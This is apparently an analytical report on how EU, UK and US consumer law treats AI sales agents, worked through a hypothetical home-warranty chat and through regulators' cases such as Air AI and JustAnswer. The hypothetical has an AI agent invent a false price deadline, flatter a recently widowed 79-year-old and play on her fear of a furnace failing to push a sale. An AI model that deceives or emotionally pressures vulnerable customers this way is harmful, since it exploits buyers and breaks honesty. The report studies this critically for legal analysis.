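| The consumer's setting | Agent with no conflict of interest | Agent whose provider earns a commission from the seller |
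|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Asks before buying | Discloses the commission and asks |
| Confirm contracts above $60 a month | Buys a $50 plan alone, asks about an $89 plan | Discloses the commission and asks about both |
| Confirm nothing | Buys either plan alone | Discloses the commission and asks about both |

Financial services fall outside Article 26, so these rules would not help with a warranty that counts as insurance.

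Dolejš reports that the law professor Christoph Busch calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal and says the disclosure should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Busch is not entirely impartial, since the impact assessment cites his work on AI agents. The Legal 500 article describes the disclosure as a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the person it acts for first.

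That description is generous, because the rule lets a conflicted agent continue once it has disclosed the conflict and the consumer has agreed. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning left most of the chatbot's influence intact. An agent that has spent ten minutes explaining why one warranty is best may not lose many sales by mentioning its commission at the end. The requirement to stop and ask for the consumer's agreement might have more effect, because it makes commission-funded agents less convenient than those that users pay for.

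A buyer's agent could spare the widow turn 8, since she would never read the company's messages, but the company might pressure the agent instead. In the bargaining experiments by Long and colleagues, sellers invented deadlines for buyers that were themselves language models. Under the DFA's recitals, a consumer would keep her rights when using an agent, even one that acts without confirmation. But a court would have to decide how to apply a test built around the average consumer to a lie that only her software received. Article 27, which relaxes some information duties when software acts on both sides, does not obviously answer that question.

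### Whether the EU needs a new law

Business groups had objected well before the proposal appeared. In a March 2026 letter, DigitalEurope's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), several associations expressed "serious and growing concern" about the direction of the work, which they thought contradicted the EU's promises of simpler rules and greater competitiveness. Their objection reflects an older argument that the existing law is broad enough and regulators should use it. This argument has some merit, since the UCPD already bans the false deadline at turn 6, its general clause can cover tactics nobody had thought of in 2005, and national courts have applied it to dark patterns.

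Both sides can cite the Fitness Check, the European Commission's 2024 evaluation of the UCPD and two other consumer directives. It covered 2017 to 2023. According to the Commission's summary, the three directives remained relevant, and their reliance on general principles had given businesses the certainty they needed. The evaluation also found gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses, and attributed some of these problems to differing national interpretations.

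Some academics want more than clarification. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that business models that depend on keeping people engaged predictably lead to manipulative design, and that the Digital Services Act is too narrow and too weakly enforced to prevent the harm. In Busch and colleagues' collection, Busch says that the DFA covers matters that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave unregulated, including buying agents. His first impression is that the new rules fit the existing framework well.

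The impact assessment estimates that the measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, puts the annual financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more. The first figure is higher partly because it includes the value of people's time. Neither figure isolates what people lose to pressure in a conversation, so they are of little use for estimating the harm from AI sales agents.

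Sibony and colleagues support much of the proposal but criticise how it is constructed. They consider the title misleading, since the regulation would also govern shops and doorstep sales, and would rather call it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation. They leave for later whether it protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices, and whether it is neutral enough between technologies. Neutrality matters because the law may treat a chat message and a telephone call differently.

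The industry's argument is right about turn 6 of the warranty conversation but weaker about turn 8. Existing law can probably be applied to turn 8, but a regulator has to argue about positions of power, awareness and professional diligence to apply it. Article 10 would be more direct, but it would replace those arguments with new ones about what counts as manipulation and as an interface. Legislators could remove much of that doubt by stating that the ban covers statements generated by a trader's software.

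Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, raises a different objection in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She credits the Commission with serious work but thinks the proposal still leaves too much to users. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* states the underlying principle that people should never have to "opt out" of exploitation. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, similarly warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner, which people click away without reading.

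The objection is strongest where the DFA relies on settings and disclosures. Consumers would have to switch off addictive features themselves, choose a level of autonomy for a buying agent, and work out what its commission means. A recently widowed woman of 79 is not well placed to do any of this. The objection is weaker against Article 10 and the blacklist, which would require nothing of her, but someone would still have to find out that turn 8 happened. EDRi had also asked for companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests, so that regulators could examine how a system influences decisions without waiting for a customer to complain.

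## The UK regulator's guidance on AI agents

While the EU debates a new regulation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published advice on the law it already enforces. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, dated 9 March 2026, is a few pages long and not legally binding. The statute behind it, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, lets the CMA fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

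### Responsibility, labels and checks

The CMA says a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The warranty company therefore couldn't defend turn 8, the question about the heat failing tonight, by saying that no employee wrote it or that a vendor built the software. The CMA suggests that businesses go through the guidance with their suppliers when they buy an agent.

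Under the guidance, a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. The case for a label is stronger on the telephone than in a chat window, as it is under the EU's disclosure duty.

The CMA wants businesses to consider, before launch, how they will prompt the agent to respect customers' legal rights and avoid misleading them, including by omission. They should also test the agent and fix any problems they find. After launch, they should keep a "human in the loop". In the CMA's examples, someone with suitable experience regularly reviews conversations and complaints rather than approving each message, so a reviewer would probably read the widow's chat only after she had paid.

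If the agent may be breaking the law, the business has to act quickly, for instance by rewriting the agent's prompts. The CMA considers speed especially important when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

The guidance mentions vulnerable customers nowhere else, and it does not mention pressure. Its four worked examples cover a marketing campaign, refunds, customer service and a deal comparison service, and they mostly concern accuracy. A company that followed them would remove the false deadline at turn 6, because offers must be genuine, but could easily leave turn 8 unchanged. A/B testing, a method the CMA mentions for comparing two versions of a system, might even entrench turn 8. If the company judged performance by sales, and the version that sends turn 8 sold more warranties, the company would choose that version.

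### What the companion paper adds on manipulation

On the same day, the CMA published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper warning that personalisation and adaptive behaviour may increase the risk of dark patterns, especially where agents "optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives". Closer personalisation could also make it harder for consumers to notice that they are being steered.

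The CMA's concern that an AI agent might not be a "faithful servant" is mainly about agents that work for the consumer. It applies more strongly to a seller's agent, which never worked for the buyer and whose sole purpose is usually to turn enquiries into purchases.

The paper's clearest legal statement is that an agent is likely to break the law if it "steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests". This statement applies to turn 8 more clearly than anything in the guidance. But it appears in a research paper that few warranty companies will read, and the CMA doesn't explain how much pressure is too much.

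The CMA also sees benefits in personalisation, since agents could spot unused subscriptions or find better deals for people who lack the time or confidence to look, including vulnerable consumers. It opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of the technology and regards existing consumer law as a strong foundation, but it lists whether current protections are adequate as an open question.

### Where UK law departs from EU law

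The 2024 Act replaced regulations that had implemented the UCPD, and much of it is similar. Schedule 20 bans 32 practices outright. One is stating a false time limit to rush the buyer, so the answer for turn 6 is the same as in the EU. The ban on persistent and unwanted solicitations covers any means other than home visits, which clearly includes chat. As in the EU, though, two pushes may not count as persistent.

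Under section 228 of the Act, a practice is still aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and it is unlawful if it is also likely to change the average consumer's decision. The factors a court or the CMA must consider largely match those in the UCPD, except that one is now whether the practice exploits any vulnerability. The table shows where the result for the warranty conversation differs.

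| Turn | EU law now in force | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| 2: the agent gives the price but doesn't mention any right to cancel | Unfair only if the omission is likely to change a buyer's decision | Unfair whatever its effect, unless the right is already apparent from the context |
| 3: she mentions her husband's death | Bereavement isn't a listed vulnerability, though a court might accept it | The list includes a person's circumstances |
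| 8: the agent uses her fear of being alone, and no employee has read the chat | The company can argue that it wasn't aware of her misfortune | The test has no awareness condition |
| 8, judged as a failure of professional diligence | The message must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision | A likely change in the decision is enough |

The difference shown in the third row removes the hardest problem in the EU analysis. The CMA's *Technical note* (2025), which compares the Act with the old regulations, confirms that the law no longer requires a misfortune to be grave or the trader to be aware of its likely effect. The company could still argue that nobody can "exploit" a weakness they don't know about, but that argument is weaker than in the EU because the legislators removed the words that supported it. The Act could therefore apply even if the agent had learned to push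 people who write as the widow does and there was no record of why.

The Act also makes it easier to judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a group is particularly vulnerable to a practice, what matters is how the average member of that group would react. The group no longer has to be clearly identifiable, and the practice can affect other people too. *Unfair commercial practices*, the CMA's general guidance on the Act, gives being in mourning as an example of vulnerable circumstances. A home warranty company should be able to foresee that some of its customers will be in mourning.

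Another change is that an aggressive practice no longer has to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. This helps less than it first appears, because the definition of undue influence still requires pressure that "significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". The company can therefore still argue that the widow had the facts.

The trader would find it harder to deny that it held a position of power. In *Unfair commercial practices*, the CMA says this power can come from the trader's expertise, the consumer's unfamiliarity with technology, or the consumer's vulnerable situation. The widow is in a vulnerable situation, and the other two sources might also apply.

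The same guidance contains an example fairly close to turn 8. Staff at a funeral director's press a recently bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin, to avoid bringing "shame" on the family. The CMA treats this as exploiting a vulnerability. Both sellers use an emotion connected with the death to get a larger sale. But a funeral can't wait long, and the widow could easily have left the warranty until the weekend. The company would say this made her freer, while the CMA would say it made the rush harder to justify.

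Professional diligence looks like the CMA's best argument. As in the EU, it doesn't require the seller to be in a position of power. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA also doesn't have to show that fear impaired the widow's ability to make an informed decision. It would only need to argue that a careful seller wouldn't have sent turn 8, and that the average recently bereaved homeowner would probably have waited if it hadn't been sent.

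### Fines, prosecutions and getting the money back

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a practice is unfair without going to court. It sends the company a provisional notice, considers the reply and then issues a final notice, which can include a fine and an order to compensate customers. The company can appeal to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland.

The maximum fine is 10% of turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. A warranty company with a turnover of £50 million could face a fine of up to £5 million. One with a turnover of £1 million could in theory be fined up to £300,000, which is 30% of its turnover.

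Aggressive selling is also a crime under the 2024 Act, punishable by up to two years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to prove intent. A business can defend itself by showing that something such as a mistake, an accident or another person's act caused the offence, and that it took all reasonable precautions. If the vendor's act or omission caused the offence, the vendor commits it too, even if it isn't a trader. This gives prosecutors a clearer basis for charging a vendor that tuned an agent to override refusals, although a prosecution over a single chat seems unlikely.

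A breach does not in itself make the contract void, so the widow does not automatically get her money back. The Act provides for new rights to undo a contract, get a discount or claim damages, but these depend on further regulations. The CMA explains that until ministers make those regulations, consumers keep the rights they had under the old rules.

### Financial products and the Consumer Duty

A warranty that pays for repairs may count as insurance in the UK. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that plans to repair or replace satellite television equipment were insurance contracts. If the home warranty is insurance, its seller must also follow the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services.

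The most important of these is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Turn 8 closely matches the FCA's examples of bad faith, which include manipulating customers' emotions to create demand for a product and exploiting someone's vulnerability in a way likely to cause detriment.

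Harm is foreseeable if a firm could reasonably have predicted it, whatever the firm knew about the particular customer. A firm that sets its agent a sales target and lets it use whatever customers disclose can predict that some of them will buy cover they can't afford. But the Duty doesn't protect customers from every purchase they might regret. If the widow understood the policy and it suited her house, the firm could argue that she had suffered no harm.

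The FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. Its guidance groups the causes into health, life events (such as bereavement), financial or emotional resilience, and capability. The FCA expects firms to recognise signs of vulnerability and respond to them, so an AI agent told of a death at turn 3 of a conversation should become more careful.

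Firms also have to monitor whether some groups of customers, including vulnerable ones, get worse results than others. This requirement suits software that learns, because comparing cancellations and missed payments between bereaved customers and everyone else might reveal pressure on people who rarely complain. The firm would need to know which customers were bereaved to make that comparison, whereas Article 13 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act gives companies a reason not to collect that information.

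Customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. If the warranty were a maintenance contract rather than insurance, the Duty would not apply.

### The CMA's first cases

None of the businesses that the CMA has fined under its new powers got into trouble for using an AI sales agent.

| Business | Conduct | Fine | Money returned to customers |
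|---|---|---|---|
| Euro Car Parks (February 2026) | Not answering the CMA's demands for information | £473,000 | None |
| AA and BSM driving schools (April 2026) | Leaving mandatory booking fees out of the initial price | £4.2 million | Over £760,000 |
| StubHub (June 2026) | Hiding mandatory ticket fees | Nearly £900,000 | Refunds to over 50,000 buyers |
| Marks Electrical (June 2026) | How it presented optional paid services at the checkout | £0.7 million | About £0.6 million |
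| Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct (by October 2026) | Online pricing practices | Over £6 million in total | Over £440,000 in total |

The CMA's first fine was over Euro Car Parks' response to its information notices, not the company's treatment of customers. Bristows' *The UK Competition and Markets Authority announces its first ever fine* recounts that the company had believed the notices were a scam. Euro Car Parks appealed, and according to CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket*, it doesn't have to pay until the court decides. The case matters for AI sales agents because the CMA would probably use the same kind of notice to demand the agents' transcripts and instructions from a company.

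DLA Piper's *The AA agrees a fine in the first CMA consumer protection enforcement* (2026) notes that the fine for the driving schools was the first for breaking consumer law itself. That fine and the one for Marks Electrical both came from settlements. Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation* puts its penalty at £1.2 million before a discount for settling.

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October the CMA had opened 20 investigations and settled seven, all about online pricing. Cochrane, the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, lists only one of the 20 under AI. It examines how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to their plans, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot. The case is not about an AI agent selling to consumers.

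The settled cases don't involve pressure on vulnerable people either, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *CMA consumer protection and greenwashing practical guide for brands* lists aggressive sales practices that prey on them among the CMA's priorities. The CMA is investigating the funeral company Dignity, many of whose customers are bereaved, but that investigation is about reviews. Pricing cases are easier to find and prove. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) reports that the CMA found some of them by using AI agents to monitor online purchases. An agent can find a hidden fee by going through a checkout, because every shopper is charged the same fee, but to find a message like turn 8 it would have to pose as a frightened widow and refuse to buy.

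### What non-binding guidance can do

The guidance on AI agents creates no new duties, but it can affect the outcome of a case. In *Unfair commercial practices*, the CMA notes that guidance can help to establish whether a trader met the standard of professional diligence. After March 2026, a company that never tested its agent or read its chats will find it harder to claim that it took all reasonable precautions. In criminal cases, the 2024 Act also treats a trader as reckless if it gives no thought to whether a practice breaches professional diligence. A trader that follows the guidance may still break the law.

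The CMA's opinion also carries unusual weight because the CMA makes the first decision. A company that disagrees has to appeal or settle, and so far most have settled. Settlements return money to customers quickly, but they have left the courts little chance to test the CMA's reading of the Act. On appeal, a company with good lawyers might persuade a court to reject the CMA's broad view of a position of power.

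Informal contact can work too. Before launching Muse, an AI agent that acts for its users, in the UK on 24 November, Meta told the CMA about its plans and then changed its terms to make them fairer, as the CMA (2026) reported that day. The CMA also sent 157 advisory and warning letters in the first year of its new powers, according to Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026). Meta had a large launch to protect and a regulator already watching it, but a small warranty company is unlikely to contact the CMA before it starts using a chatbot.

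Guidance could tell such a company that it should keep its transcripts, report its results and end the sales pitch when a customer says no, but it can't force the company to do so. The CMA could add a fifth worked example, in which a customer mentions a bereavement and declines to buy, and explain what the agent may say next. This would take about a page and wouldn't need a vote in Parliament.

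## The Air AI case and the US Federal Trade Commission's powers

The nearest US equivalent of the CMA is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and, unlike EU and UK law, has no separate category for aggressive selling. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, an Arizona company that sold AI telephone agents to businesses. The charges concerned what Air AI told its business customers, not what the agents said to the people they called, so the case does not directly test how US law treats AI agents that pressure buyers.

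### What Air AI sold

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) names Air AI, five related companies and their three owners. The defendants told entrepreneurs and small firms that the software could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes, sound like "a REAL human" and do the whole job of a sales representative. In a marketing video, they compared the software with an average employee, who takes vacations and burns out, and promised that a business could "instantly hire 100,000 reps".

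A package of coaching and software called the Access Card cost between $15,000 and $30,000. A licence to use the agents and resell them to other businesses usually cost between $25,000 and $100,000. The FTC estimates that customers paid roughly $19 million from February 2023 onwards.

According to the FTC, the agents often couldn't place outbound calls, book appointments or take down an email address. One licence holder spent months building a test agent for a construction firm but never showed it to the firm. The agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions he hadn't prepared it for. Agents that worked this badly could hardly have pressured anybody into buying, which may be one reason the FTC describes no harm to the people they called.

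Air AI's promises about money were just as inflated. The company claimed in marketing videos that a licence holder who brought in one client with 12,000 AI reps would earn $1 million a month. Contracts for the Access Card guaranteed customers a full refund if they did not use it to generate at least double its cost within six months. In August 2024, one of the owners emailed customers waiting for refunds to say the company had run out of cash. The FTC alleges that the company kept selling licences after that.

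### Pressure that the FTC described but did not charge

Air AI's own sales calls used some of the tactics in the warranty conversation. The company told prospects that licences were limited and that they might miss out if they delayed. It also appeared to set its prices by what each customer could pay. One woman had already taken out a $15,000 personal loan when the company persuaded her to open a credit card with a $4,500 limit. She refused to spend the full limit, so Air AI called her and negotiated until she paid another $1,000. The FTC doesn't say whether people or software made these calls.

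That sequence of a refusal, another approach and a payment resembles turns 7 to 10 of the warranty conversation. But the FTC included it only as background. Its four charges were:

- false or unsupported claims about earnings
- false promises of refunds
- misrepresenting the product's performance, the refund terms or the likely earnings in telephone sales
- failing to give buyers of licences the documents that federal rules require for business opportunities, along with false earnings claims and unpaid refunds under the same rules

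These charges were sensible. The false promises were in videos, emails and contracts, so the FTC could compare them with what customers received. To prove unfair pressure, it would have had to show how the calls affected each customer's judgement. But because the FTC did not allege unfair pressure, the case set no precedent on it, even for the business customers who experienced it.

The two sides settled in March 2026. The FTC filed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) as a proposal for the judge to sign. The order sets a judgment of $18 million, of which the defendants have to pay $50,000, about 26 cents for every $100 that customers spent. It suspends the rest because the defendants couldn't pay, but they will owe the full amount if they lied about their finances. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

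The order bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about anything else they sell. It doesn't ban them from selling AI agents. One clause forbids them from helping others misrepresent a material fact, which could apply if they supplied a warranty company with an agent that invented deadlines. Nothing in the order clearly covers an agent that makes only true claims but keeps pressing buyers after they refuse.

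### Deception from the buyer's point of view

In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained how it applies the ban on deception. It looks for a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled.

The false deadline at turn 6 of the warranty conversation easily meets this test. The agent states outright that the price ends today, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A company can't avoid liability by correcting the claim in its terms of service, because the FTC considers the whole transaction and doubts that fine print can correct a false statement. Under its policy statement, the FTC is cautious about cases involving cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since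 sellers of those have little reason to lie. That caution doesn't apply to a five-year warranty, which is not cheap, bought often or easy to evaluate.

When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its examples include older people and the terminally ill, who may be especially receptive to exaggerated claims about cures. The Air AI order uses the same idea to define a clear disclosure.

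This could matter at turn 8, where the agent asks what the widow would do if the heat failed tonight. If a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A frightened 79-year-old woman might reasonably take the question as a warning that her furnace is about to fail, even if a younger homeowner would see it as a sales pitch. The company could argue that it advertises to homeowners in general and doesn't target older people. But the agent wrote turn 8 for a customer who had just given her age, and the FTC's summary of its test also covers practices that primarily *affect* a group. The FTC might still need evidence, such as a survey, that people like her read the question that way.

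The warranty's terms might provide a simpler argument. Many home warranties have a waiting period, often 30 days, before they pay for repairs. If this one does, buying it tonight would not cover a furnace that fails tonight, though the message in turn 8 implies that it would. The FTC could then treat the message as an ordinary misleading claim about the product, without addressing fear or grief.

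Without a waiting period, the deception theory is weak at turn 8. It is even weaker at turn 4, where the agent calls the widow strong and sensible, because the compliment makes no claim about the warranty. The agent's silence about cancellation at turn 2 is also less of a problem in the US than in Europe, because US federal law gives no general right to cancel an online purchase. Some states, however, give buyers of service contracts a short period to change their minds.

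### Unfairness and the buyer who could have left

A practice can be unfair even if every statement in it is true. To be unfair under the FTC Act, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets out this test in its case against Genesis Tech, a group that sells app subscriptions.

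The test doesn't depend on what the seller knew, which avoids the problem of awareness in EU law. It could even cover an agent that learned in training, without anyone noticing, to pressure grieving customers, if the FTC could show the injury.

The widow agreed to pay $5,340, but if the warranty saves her $3,000 in repairs over five years, her financial loss is $2,340. That is still a lot for many pensioners, and the FTC could also count the losses of other customers who received similar messages. The company would point to the benefits of a patient agent that answers questions at any hour, but the agent could provide all of those benefits without turn 8. The comparison should therefore mainly concern the benefit that messages like turn 8 add for buyers, which is very small.

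The hardest part is whether the widow could reasonably have avoided the loss. In the Genesis Tech case, the FTC says that consumers couldn't prevent charges they didn't know about. But the widow knew the price, could have closed the chat and chose to pay. The company would argue that she therefore had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the purchase.

The FTC's best reply is in its 1980 policy letter on unfairness, which recognises that sellers can obstruct a free decision without hiding anything. One of its examples is a seller who dismantles a home appliance for "inspection" and won't put it back together until the owner signs a service contract. The Holland Furnace Company had used a similar method on customers' furnaces, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the company in 1961. The letter also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling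 fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

Turn 8 is milder than either. The furnace still works, the warranty is real, and nobody is withholding parts of the heating system. The argument is stronger for the whole conversation than for that one message. Waiting to ask her son was a sensible way for the widow to avoid a bad purchase, but the false deadline implied that waiting would cost her money. If the company removed the deadline, she could wait without that threat, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that fear alone had prevented her from doing so. A court might accept this for someone widowed a month earlier, but none of the FTC's AI cases described here tests the argument.

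### Subscription cases and a chatbot that asked for payment

The FTC has much more experience with dark patterns in sign-up and cancellation processes. Its main tool is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. The seller must clearly disclose the terms, get express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

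| Case | What the FTC alleged | Settlement, or what the FTC asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime (settled 2025) | Amazon enrolled people without proper consent and made cancelling difficult | $2.5 billion |
| Cleo AI, a cash advance app (settled 2025) | Cleo exaggerated how much users could borrow and how fast, and prevented those who still owed money from cancelling their subscriptions | $17 million |
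| JustAnswer (sued January 2026) | A chatbot invited people to join for $1 or $5 without mentioning a much larger monthly fee | Refunds, civil penalties and a court order |
| Genesis Tech (sued June 2026) | Quizzes led people to payment pages that hid recurring charges | Refunds and a court order |

AARP, which represents older Americans, also lists Adobe's $150 million settlement in 2026 and a lawsuit against Uber. The Cleo AI case concerned cash advances and cancellation, not an AI agent talking people into a purchase.

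In the JustAnswer case, a chat interface itself drew people into paying. The company connects customers with experts such as vets, lawyers and mechanics. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) says that customers first have to talk to a chatbot, usually called Pearl, which introduces itself as the expert's assistant. Pearl asks about the problem, such as a pet's itching, and then offers "a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)". It adds that it will brief the vet while the customer fills in the form.

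When customers submitted the form, JustAnswer charged the joining fee and a first monthly fee of $28 to $125. In the version the FTC captured in March 2025, the monthly fee appeared in small print above the payment button, while Pearl's $5 offer stayed on the screen in larger type. Between February 2020 and July 2024, the company's staff logged 679,035 complaints from people who hadn't known about the recurring membership. One employee wrote that customers "feel scammed". According to PPC Land, JustAnswer maintains that it met or exceeded all disclosure requirements.

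The conversation probably made the offer more effective. Someone who has just described a sick dog to an assistant, and been told that a vet will know about it in a moment, has good reason to type in a card number quickly. But the FTC's case would be much the same if a banner had displayed the $5 offer.

The case was also relatively easy to document. Pearl made essentially the same offer to everybody, so investigators could take a screenshot of it, and customers complained once the larger charge appeared on their statements. The warranty company, by contrast, told the widow the monthly price, the term and the total at turn 2, and her statement will show the $89 she expected. ROSCA might not cover her contract at all, since the act doesn't obviously apply to a fixed five-year agreement unless it renews automatically.

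Genesis Tech's websites came closer to pressuring buyers. One offered a quiz about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that, according to the FTC, gave a result of at least some ADHD whatever people answered. The next page had a ten-minute countdown. Visitors who hesitated could spin a wheel for an extra discount, which always landed on the largest one and restarted the countdown. As with Air AI, the FTC described the false urgency in detail but brought no separate charge for it. The charges concerned undisclosed terms, unauthorised payments and obstacles to cancelling.

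### When the vendor supplies the lie

The FTC can also pursue a company that gives someone else the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. This could make the vendor of an AI sales agent liable along with the company that uses it. In May 2026, the FTC used this theory in settlements over a marketing service called Active Listening.

Cox Media Group told small businesses that the service used AI to listen to people's conversations through their smart devices and target advertisements at them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling email lists. Two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, had supplied Cox with misleading marketing materials and sales presentations. The National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) reports that Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the suppliers $25,000 each, under proposed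 orders still subject to public comment.

The FTC set out limits to the theory in December 2025, when it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the FTC criticised the breadth of the original charge. The Cox case fits what the FTC described as a proper and traditional use of the theory, against companies that supply deceptive marketing material to sellers who then use it on consumers.

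Applied to the false deadline at turn 6, the distinction might work out as follows.

| What the vendor supplied | Likely position of the vendor |
|---|---|
| A sales script containing "the price ends today", whether or not it is true | Similar to Cox's two suppliers, so liability is likely |
| An agent that it tuned to close sales and that it knows invents deadlines | Uncertain, since nobody wrote the false line but the vendor knew to expect it |
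| A general-purpose model that the warranty company instructed | Similar to Rytr, so liability is unlikely |

The middle row probably matters most for AI sales agents, because a model can produce a false deadline that isn't in any script. The FTC could argue that an agent that regularly makes false claims is itself deceptive sales material. The vendor would reply that the agent has many honest uses. This kind of argument seems to have gained ground since the Rytr decision. A vendor that earns a fee on each sale, as Sierra does with some clients, might find it harder to argue that it only supplies tools.

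If turn 8 isn't deceptive, this theory doesn't cover it. A case against a vendor that supplied a script full of true but frightening questions would not be the kind the FTC called traditional.

### Refunds since AMG Capital

For about forty years, the FTC obtained most of its refunds for fraud victims through federal courts under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows courts to order a company to stop breaking the law but not to award money. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given in April, the agency accepted that the Court was right and asked Congress to restore the power to seek refunds this way.

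The FTC can still get refunds fairly directly when a seller breaks certain rules or statutes, including ROSCA and the rules on telephone sales and business opportunities. This is one reason complaints such as the one against Air AI combine the general ban in Section 5 with more specific ones. To get refunds for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then file a second case in federal court, where it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

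The widow's purchase would probably fall under this slower route, because she bought in a text chat, which the telephone rules don't cover, and her contract may not be a subscription under ROSCA. The false deadline could well count as dishonest, but the company would have a decent defence for turn 8. If the agent had said the same things in a phone call, the false deadline might have breached the telephone rules and made a refund easier to get, even though the pressure on her would have been similar.

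A company can still agree to pay more than a court could immediately order. Cox and its suppliers agreed to refunds for their customers even though the FTC alleged only Section 5 violations. In the Air AI case, the FTC had the specific rules it needed, but most of the money was gone.

Unlike the CMA, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence that violates only Section 5. The widow can't sue under Section 5 herself, because only the FTC can enforce it.

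### The FTC's current AI cases

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly targeted companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, a practice lawyers call AI washing. DLA Piper counts thirteen since 2024, and seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Air AI and Cox both fit this pattern. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Congress in April 2026 that such cases encourage growth in the AI market by targeting "bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

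This approach follows the White House's 2025 AI action plan. According to CFO Dive, the plan called for a review of investigations begun under the previous administration, to remove legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cited the plan when it set aside the Rytr order. Under this policy, the FTC could still easily challenge a false deadline, because it is a lie. A case against turn 8 would need a newer and more contestable theory of unfairness, which a company could easily describe as a burden on innovation.

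The FTC gives priority to protecting older people, but the examples in its April testimony are mainly of outright fraud, such as tech support scams and debt relief companies that pretended to be banks. Those cases differ from one in which a legitimate company sells a real warranty too insistently.

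## US rules on AI calls and on revealing that a seller is a machine

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Unless an exemption applies, the act bans calling a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice "without the prior express consent of the called party" (quoted in the National Law Review). A similar ban covers mobile phones. The ruling applies equally to honest companies selling real warranties, although the FCC (2024) presented it as a way to fight voice-cloning scams. Such a company can break the law just by placing the call without consent, whatever its agent says about the product.

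### Consent and how a customer withdraws it

A sales call with an AI voice requires written consent, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains. The buyer can sign electronically, but the form must mention calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the seller can't make signing it a condition of buying. A tick box on a quote form can meet these requirements, though someone who ticks it probably expects a recording rather than a machine that can hold a conversation.

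Later in 2024, the FCC proposed rules that would have required callers to get consumers' specific consent to AI-generated communications and to disclose the AI at the start of each call or text, according to Mondaq's *Let's Be Real, AI TCPA Lawsuits Are on the Rise*. A bill in Congress would also require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human. It was still pending in May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

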